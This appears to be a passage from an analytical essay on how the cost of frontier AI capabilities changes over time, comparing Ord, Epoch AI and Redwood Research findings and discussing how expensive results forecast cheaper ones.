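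Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks what it costs to do the longest tasks that the newest agents can manage. Epoch AI asks what happens to the cost of a task after some model can do it. If the starting price of each year's new capabilities rises while the price of any given capability falls, the wait for the newest capability grows each year by

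ln(yearly rise in starting price) ÷ ln(yearly price-fall factor)

Gundlach and colleagues' ranges imply that the wait grows by between about half a year and 1.8 years every year. The low end combines a threefold rise with a tenfold fall, and the high end an 18-fold rise with a fivefold fall. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore keep gaining capabilities while falling further behind the frontier.

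Researchers disagree about whether frontier capabilities are becoming less affordable. Ord found moderate evidence that the cost of agents per hour of human work was rising exponentially. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an agent uses more tokens on a longer task, just as a person needs more hours, so it compares the agent's cost with the cost of having a person do the same work. It found that the ratio of these costs had not increased across successive frontier models at their 50% time horizons. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

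Epoch AI's question is the relevant one for estimating how long a high price will keep an existing capability out of reach. Every estimate at a fixed benchmark score shows a substantial fall in price. Ord's argument matters more for estimating how far the cheapest systems will trail the best ones.

### Using expensive results to anticipate cheap ones

An expensive enhancement can give early warning of what cheap systems will do later. A scaffold that costs $1,000 a task may be irrelevant to most actors today, but an evaluator who excludes it because of its price may miss a capability that many people can afford in two years. The expensive system can also speed up the fall in price, because developers can train cheaper models on its successful outputs.

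If a report gives token counts and dated prices, readers can update the cost of such a result, but only for the same method. The expensive o3-preview run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. With that many tokens, a puzzle would cost $10 if the price were about 18 cents per million tokens, and $0.52 if it were less than one cent per million, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have used far fewer tokens. Finding the current cost of the same result requires running a current model on the same tasks.

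The forecast is weaker when the expensive system depended on a scaffold or training designed for the benchmark. The price of that benchmark performance may fall quickly without similar tasks becoming any cheaper. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below some minimum size may not be able to work well as general agents, no matter how much they are trained on a larger model's outputs.

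Lower prices are of limited help with tasks much longer than a model can usually complete. Suppose the chance of success halves with each additional hour of work in the task. A ten-hour task then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If every attempt cost the same, a tenfold fall in price would allow ten times as many attempts for the same money, which would only make up for making the task 3.3 hours longer. Longer attempts usually cost more, so the real gain would be smaller. Doing much longer tasks at a reasonable cost would require a more reliable model.

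The formula applies only to capabilities that some system already has. If no system can do a task at any price, there is no current cost to put into the formula, and the wait depends on when someone builds a system that can.
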